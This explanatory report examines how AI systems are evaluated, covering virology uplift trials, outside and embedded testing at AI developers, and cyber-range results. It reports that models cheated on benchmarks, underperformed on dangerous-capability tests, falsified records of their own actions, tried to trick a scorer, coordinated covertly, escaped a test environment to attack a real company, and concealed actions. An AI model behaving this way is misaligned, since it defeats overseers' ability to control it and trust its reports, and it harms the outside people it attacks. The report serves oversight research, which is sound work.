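Benchmarks also become less useful through saturation, when so many models score near the top that the benchmark no longer separates them. Desai and colleagues compared the best model with the median one on each of their 56 benchmarks, and dropped four because the gap was under 0.05 on a normalised scale. A regulator could still learn from a saturated test of dangerous knowledge that most models have the knowledge, but not which of them could do more with it. A risk threshold set on such a test wouldn't distinguish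 between them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* warns that its own thresholds could be obsolete within months.

### Biology as a test of prediction

In biology, researchers have measured both benchmark scores and real ability, so it is possible to check whether the two go together. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. A typical question lists several statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones. The experts could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model still outperformed 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives troubleshooting figures of 43.8% for a leading model and 22.1% for experts.

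Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues tested whether beginners using such models would do well in a laboratory, as a regulator who saw only those scores might expect. They randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with no instruction except safety training and a short course in using AI. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

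Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The difference was not statistically significant. In a companion survey, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

The trial could have missed a real effect, though, because there were far fewer completions than the researchers had planned for. By their own calculation, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They would have missed even a tripling of the odds about one time in four. The uncertainty range for the ratio between the two groups' completion rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large hindrance or a large benefit.

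The models did seem to help somewhat on less demanding measures. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect but makes a threefold improvement unlikely.

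AI helped much more on written and computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave novices hard biology problems from eight benchmarks, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Access to AI raised overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices with AI beat the experts' average of 22.2%. The two studies' results are worth comparing because they used models from about the same period.

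| What novices had to do | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Grow cells in a laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Complete all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The comparison is rough, because the written study was much smaller and its participants came from different backgrounds. Still, the test score predicted how much a model could help with the test itself much better than it predicted success in the laboratory. Earlier results had also suggested this. GPT-4 answered 60% to 75% of the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge correctly, while experts scored about 60% on the biology part. Yet *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* cites several studies in which models of that generation gave people no significant advantage over an internet search.

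Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for the models to examine, so more skilful users might have benefited more.

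Some of the obstacles came from the models, which often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Choosing sequences and materials is a digital task, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools specialised in biology make far fewer errors of this kind. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are well behind the best ones of December 2026, and the researchers say its result may not be an appropriate estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together. It is therefore good evidence that a high score can overstate the help novices get, but not that today's models would give them little help.

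### Can a low score rule out danger?

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that overstating a model's risk is safer than understating it. If laboratory work is harder than answering questions, a model that fails the questions should be of little use in the laboratory. Regulators could then clear low-scoring models on benchmarks alone and save the slow experiments for the rest.

This reasoning works best for a step that an attacker can't avoid. The chance of completing a whole project is never higher than the chance of completing its hardest step:

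P(all steps succeed) ≤ the smallest P(step succeeds)

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for models that use tools and work through tasks, recommends choosing tasks that match the successive steps on a path to harm. A consistently low score on one necessary step would then be stronger evidence of low risk than a low average over miscellaneous questions. For example, if people using a model completed three necessary steps 90% of the time but the fourth only 5% of the time, they would complete the whole path at most 5% of the time.

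However, a model's benchmark score is not an upper limit on what people can achieve with it. The inequality applies to the person and the model together, while a benchmark usually tests the model alone. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often did better than novices using them, which fits the defenders' argument. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, with novices using AI scoring 27.8% and the best model alone scoring 21.1%. These novices could consult several models and check one against another, as an attacker could. An attacker might also pay someone to do a step the model can't do.

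A model may also score low for reasons other than inability. Some testers count refusals as wrong answers. Developers can train a model to forget hazardous facts, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that a lower WMDP score afterwards doesn't show that the capability has gone completely or for good. Eriksson and colleagues cite an experiment where researchers got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while still performing well on harmless ones. A model might also underperform on purpose without being told to if it could tell that it was being tested, as discussed in a later section.

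Developers sometimes claim to have ruled out more than their evidence allows, even when they run experiments with people instead of benchmarks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with the help of either Beam, a new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one participant's result was an outlier and the difference was not statistically significant. The developer concluded that neither model offers material help to novices. However, a trial that small could easily miss a serious effect, and comparing two models doesn't show how much either helps beyond an internet search. The developer did treat the trial as only one piece of evidence among several.

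Even when low scores are trustworthy, they tend to clear the models that regulators worried about least. Hazardous knowledge rises with general capability (the study by Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.88), so the low scorers are mostly weak models. The leading model had already outscored most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Knowledge tests like these are therefore unlikely to give the most capable models the low score that the argument depends on. A regulator could still use low scores to excuse weaker models from more expensive tests, after checking that the benchmark covers a step that an attacker couldn't get done some other way.

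## How do outsiders test a model before and after release?

Before a release, outside testers usually send tasks to the model through an online interface, under a confidentiality agreement that also governs what they may publish. After the release, they can test the public product without the company's permission, but they still need its cooperation to investigate an incident or see how its own staff use AI. How much they can learn therefore depends largely on what the company shows them.

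### One test from contract to publication

In June 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR published a summary of its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the summary before publication. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for such work, though developers give it free use of their models.

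METR mainly tested what GPT-5.6 Sol could do on software and research tasks. It reasoned that limited ability, more than good intentions, keeps current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. It wanted to know whether the model could fully automate AI research, which would let a developer improve its models with little human involvement.

OpenAI supplied the following:

- the final version of the model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, both through an interface that lets the testers' software send requests to OpenAI's computers
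- the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers
- a guide to setting up Codex, the software through which the model works on code
- updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's evidence on risk.

METR's summary doesn't give the number of days the testers had. Testers can gain time by starting on an unfinished model. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the launch candidates. But further training may change the model, so testers have to repeat at least some of the work on the final version.

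METR started its test of GPT-5.6 Sol with a benchmark, its Time Horizon 1.1 suite of software tasks. METR rates each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would need, then estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The testers also had to check how the model reached its answers, because it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It based its conclusion partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

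Other testers would have chosen different methods. OpenAI describes its outside tests as open-ended, with each team using its own approach. It lists tests of GPT-5 for deception, cyberattack skills and planning laboratory work. Cyber specialists can go beyond a question-and-answer benchmark by building a simulated company network, giving the model access to part of it and recording how much further it gets. Red-teamers can spend their time on whichever weakness looks most promising. Uplift studies, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, are the hardest to fit in before a launch.

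METR drafted its summary and OpenAI reviewed it. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone. METR reports that the review did not lead it to change any conclusion or soften its tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the test as robust formal oversight, though it considers the exercise a clear step forward.

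Testers can make a developer's influence easier to see by publishing their reviews from before and after the developer responds. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which the company argued that its models posed little risk. METR released its original review, an updated version that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, and an appendix on the differences between the two. It advised readers to rely on the original.

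### What each level of access shows

OpenAI gave METR several kinds of access at once, and each helps answer a different question. The table lists the main levels of access, roughly from least to most.

| Access | What testers can learn | What they still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the model and its filters respond to an ordinary customer | Whether a refusal conceals a dangerous ability |
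| Early access through an interface | The same, while the developer can still fix problems | How the company trained the model and uses it internally |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who defeated the safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to defeat |
| The model's written reasoning | Signs of cheating, deception or awareness of the test | Any reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
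| Internal documents and answers from staff | Past incidents, the company's own test results and its monitoring methods | Whatever the company didn't hand over |
| Employee-like access | Live systems, logs and training runs, with the chance to follow up surprises | Anything outside the agreed scope |

The level of access testers need depends on the question. They can measure how much the safeguards achieve by comparing the public product with a version without them, but they can't learn from either version whether the company would notice one of its own models misbehaving on an internal project.

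Documents and interviews help with that last kind of question. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company supplied existing internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. This access also lets outsiders check the company's summaries. In the February 2026 report, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

In early 2026, METR ran an exercise that covered several developers at once. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and information about how the developer used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each developer. The developers then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR designed the exercise to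 assess companies at regular intervals, whether or not they were about to release anything.

Brundage and colleagues have proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an assessment deserves. At the lowest level, assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described the lowest level as the peak of current practice and the upper two as not yet feasible. By that scale, a regulator who receives a typical pre-release report must still place considerable trust in the developer.

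### Government testers in the United States and Britain

Government institutes test models under similar voluntary arrangements. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI concentrates on dangers to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where government staff may have classified knowledge that private testers lack.

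The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also relies on agreement with developers, since no British law requires them to hand over a model. Its specialists use benchmarks, simulated networks and attacks on safeguards, including the timed searches for a general bypass described earlier. The institute publishes some results itself, and developers publish others in the documents they release with new models.

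A voluntary agreement lets the developer decide in part what to disclose. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with both governments' institutes and with private testers, and that it reports on their findings "where possible and relevant". A company can also decline a test or give the institute less time than it wanted. But a voluntary agreement can be quicker to set up than a law, and a developer may be more willing to share a version of its model that lacks safeguards if the testers can't punish it for the result.

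### Testing after release

Some testing is easier after release, because anyone with an account can try the product and anyone can download a model with public weights. METR has tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement. CAISI also evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025, after their release. Governments can use such tests to examine foreign models whose developers would not sign an agreement with them.

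Products keep changing, so test results should expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that each set of findings list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. They would use automated checks for things that change quickly, such as a product's settings, and periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. A major update or a serious incident would prompt an extra review. Testers would not have to repeat a month of work after every small adjustment, provided the developer tells them about the changes that matter.

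Companies can also pay outsiders to report flaws, much as software firms pay for reports of security bugs. Gray Swan's prize competitions work similarly. A reward attracts people the company would never have thought to hire, but they tend to look for the flaws that earn money. A regulator also can't infer much from a lack of reports, which may mean that the safeguards are strong or that the prize was too small.

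Independent researchers who look for problems in a model risk losing their accounts if the company's terms forbid attempts to defeat its safeguards, and they may worry about legal action. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" that protect good-faith safety research if the researchers follow established good practice.

Outsiders may also investigate after something has gone wrong. In July and August 2026, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, but couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that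 they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Better preparation could have removed some of these obstacles. During that investigation, METR published a guide covering which questions outside investigators should answer after such an incident, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. If a company agrees to these terms in advance, it can't negotiate them during a crisis, when it has the most to hide.

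Some risks become visible only after a model's public release. Millions of users will try requests that no tester considered, and some will combine the model with tools that did not exist during the tests. People may become dependent on a chatbot over months of use, which a test lasting a few weeks would miss. Brundage and colleagues include addiction and the encouragement of self-harm among the risks auditors should cover. Misuse spread over many accounts or conversations also cannot be observed until there are real customers to monitor.

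Other risks arise before release, because developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments, sometimes long before customers can buy them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy in use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it carries out the kind of assessment it recommends. But METR, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the conventional way, reached a similar view, writing that an ordinary pre-release test can't establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because testers would need deep access to its internal systems.

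### Embedded assessments

An embedded assessment gives outsiders that deeper access, usually by having them work in the developer's offices. Banking, nuclear power and meat production already have resident inspectors. METR carried out the first such assessment of a leading AI developer in March 2026, when one employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood then spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

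In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues published the most detailed proposal for on-site assessments, which they expect to have several advantages over remote testing. A company can show sensitive systems more safely on its own premises, and an evaluator who finds something odd can ask the responsible engineer about it the same day. Evaluators who already know the systems can also respond faster after an incident.

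The paper breaks the design of an assessment into seven questions.

| Question | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; the model's alignment | All three as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
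| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protections | Agree on all four in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
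| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government |

The first row determines what the evaluators do each day. To examine monitoring, they check whether it covers the agents' important actions and reliably flags harmful ones, and whether somebody reviews the flags. To examine permissions, they look at what the company forbids its agents to do and try to get an agent to do it. To examine alignment, they would test throughout the model's life whether it pursues the aims its developer intended, and consider whether current training methods will still work on more capable models.

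Under the recommendation on access, evaluators would receive whatever they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information before publication. The evaluators would keep control of the text and tell readers whether any redactions affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish a plan stating which of the evaluators' recommendations it accepted.

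Continuous assessment is the most demanding of these recommendations. It lets evaluators check whether a fix still works three months later, and makes it harder for a company to hide or correct problems just before a visit. It also takes more of the company's staff time and exposes more of its secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and requiring a cooling-off period before they join a competitor. The researchers would accept periodic visits of flexible length, with extra investigations after major events, as an interim measure.

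The proposal has little practical experience behind it. Charnock and colleagues could draw on two short engagements when they wrote, one by a single person and the other limited to one incident. These showed that outsiders can do useful work inside an AI company for a few days or weeks, but not yet that they can keep up with a company's work all year.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun longer arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It wants evaluators to examine this material and share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

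Six METR employees work as independent evaluators at Anthropic, with company equipment and desks, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

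METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) opens by stating that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers could therefore tell which conclusions relied on evidence they couldn't check.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month after Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. A delay gives the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. It could also hide unfavourable findings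 until after a launch, so its length and the reason for it matter.

The details vary by assessor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* each set out their own organization's terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the other two assessors.

| Assessor | What it does at OpenAI | Particular terms |
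|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI must formally confirm what its staff told Apollo before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), with a test of monitoring likely to follow | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
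| Transluce | Spends six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyses models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's restriction on conversations with staff could keep important claims from being published. Suppose an engineer tells the evaluators that the company often ignores a certain alarm. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the evaluators find no record of it, they can't publish the claim, but they may state that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits their conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

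Transluce will have access to at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models, but its public report can cover only released ones. This restricts the programme where it could be most useful, because the main argument for embedding evaluators is that they can examine risks from models the public can't yet use. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

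OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outsiders employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz judged that the pilot didn't fulfil the promise, though he welcomed the choice of assessors. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't yet settled the details.

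## What have external tests found, and what have they missed?

External testers have shown that some models can break into a well-defended computer network, and they have found weaknesses in an AI company's oversight that the company didn't know about. But no outside tester publicly warned of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, although METR had published a test of one of those models about two weeks earlier. Testing has also caused problems, because some models attacked real people and organisations during tests.

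### Two models against a hardened network

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in Zero Energy.

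Each run began with a model in control of one computer that could reach the network, but the model had no login details for the company's systems. AISI's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin report the following results.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
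|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Twelve runs are few, but twelve successes in a row still set a useful lower limit on the success rate *p*, by the same 95% calculation as for a test with no failures:

*p*^12 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.78

GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network under these conditions is therefore probably at least 78%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is less certain because it leaves out runs that didn't finish. The bigger uncertainty is how closely the test resembles a real attack.

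| Condition | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off | Overstates what an ordinary customer could do |
| Protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions | Overstates success against a company with security staff |
| An error in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended | Makes the attack easier |
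| Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Makes the attack easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or outdated equipment | Could make the attack easier or harder |
| Nobody steered the models | Understates what a skilled attacker could do with a model's help |

AISI had planned for the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the router error let them reach protected internal systems directly. The runs therefore provide little evidence about whether the models could have completed that first stage. The models still had to defeat the hardened systems behind those machines, and AISI reports that they did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks.

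The lack of defenders probably matters more for real risk. An intrusion that takes 15 hours gives a security team time to notice and stop it. However, attacks this cheap can be worth trying even if they often fail. If defenders stopped nine attempts in ten and each attempt cost $168, a successful intrusion would cost an attacker about $1,680 in model use.

That calculation assumes that the attacker has a model without safeguards, which customers normally don't. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AISI result therefore measures the model's capability, not the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. It applies more directly to people who steal the model's weights and to developers who run their models internally with the filters off.

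The test had some consequences outside AISI. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, a rating for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of these models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. But AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 and published its results on December 1, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model.

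### Could OpenAI have learned this from a benchmark?

OpenAI had largely reached the same conclusion by itself. Its preliminary tests could not rule out a Critical level in Astra, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch. Zero Energy also resembles a benchmark, since it has a fixed goal that the model either reaches or doesn't. OpenAI's staff could have run the same test if the company had owned such a network. AISI contributed a harder task and gave the public evidence from a body that doesn't sell the model.

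Easier benchmarks would have been less informative. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill. A perfect score doesn't show how much further the model could go. The security company Irregular also gave short tasks to GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model succeeded at 100% of the tasks that simulated network attacks and the older one at 94%. But on Zero Energy, the older model failed every time and the newer one solved every completed run.

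Irregular's overall conclusion was milder than AISI's. It found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two results can both be right, because Irregular used different targets, and AISI's network, which had a router error and some protections off, may not count as fully hardened. Irregular also found almost no improvement in evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Evasion would matter more on a network with active defenders, so this finding is a reason to doubt that AISI's success rate would carry over to such a network.

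A test also covers only one version of a model. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's test on a weakly defended network in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. But the newer version also solved a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had solved, in three of ten attempts.

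### Weak points in Anthropic's oversight

During a three-week review at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, nobody had known about them. A misbehaving agent might have used these weaknesses, but their existence isn't evidence that any agent had done so.

A fixed benchmark of known tricks can measure what share of them the monitoring catches, but Anthropic couldn't have found these gaps with one, because somebody has to think of a trick before adding it to the benchmark. Anthropic's own red team could have done similar open-ended testing and might have found them in time. One outsider found several gaps in three weeks while looking at only part of the monitoring, so more probably remained.

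After the pilot, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called embedded evaluators key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. It is hard to say how much safer the review made Anthropic, because no one has published how often the company's monitoring failed before and after.

### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was running a benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, which requires an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

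Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board in one of the company's internal systems. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents divided up work, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others.

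Hugging Face found that the attackers carried out about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first problematic behaviour. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

The outside investigators improved on early accounts of the attack, which had described an attempt to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators also found that agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained at least one successful falsification, though every case the investigators saw was small.

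A benchmark score would not have shown any of this. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the required proof without breaking into anything. They held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have cheated and received higher scores.

Ordinary external testing did not reveal the danger either. About 95% of the agents ran on a prototype that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company never intended to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June. METR had seen the model cheat on individual tasks, but it was testing through an online interface and couldn't watch thousands of copies sharing OpenAI's internal systems. Several researchers told the investigators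 that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, so testers with employee-like access might have heard about this in time.

Wijk and colleagues were frank about the limits of their own work:

- **Scope:** OpenAI restricted the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13. This excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans to prevent a repeat.
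- **Evidence:** OpenAI selected the records. The investigators had about 285 at first and received a broader set of 1,196 only on their third visit. They estimate that they finally had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in the main week.
- **Analysis:** The AI agents that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made errors and sometimes described malicious actions too charitably. The investigators could not rule out that the agents had lied.
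- **Publication:** OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigators also edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to its comments. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report says so.

The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They acknowledge that this worry affected some judgment calls during drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies to let it in, which can create a conflict of interest similar to the one created by payment. A legal duty to admit investigators would weaken that conflict.

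These limits weaken the investigators' account of the agents' motives more than their findings about the message board's size and number of participants. Those findings rest on a large set of records, and the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. The account of motives depends more on summaries by unreliable AI agents. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's remedies, so the report provides no independent evidence that they would prevent another attack.

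### A government evaluation of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing body, published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones that CAISI built with universities and other government agencies. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on that model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had hidden in their tasks.

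DeepSeek could have run most of these tests itself, since they were benchmarks and many were public. CAISI made the comparison and published the unfavourable result, which a developer has less reason to do.

But CAISI has interests too, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. The commerce secretary presented the evaluation as evidence that American AI dominates. The American models' 8% rate on a well-known jailbreak also doesn't show how they would do against a new one. And because DeepSeek's weights are public, a better refusal rate would have offered little protection against a determined attacker. The test is better evidence about the risk to companies that use DeepSeek's models as agents, because those companies don't want their agents to obey a stranger's instructions.

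### When testing causes harm

Testers want realistic conditions, but these can lead a model to hack real systems during a test. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that somebody had left exposed.

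Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four such cases. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They broke into real outside systems, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

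In a separate incident at AISI in July, an agent did try to conceal its actions. The institute was comparing two simulated networks, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 actions outside the test's limits that targeted real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
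|---|---|---|---|
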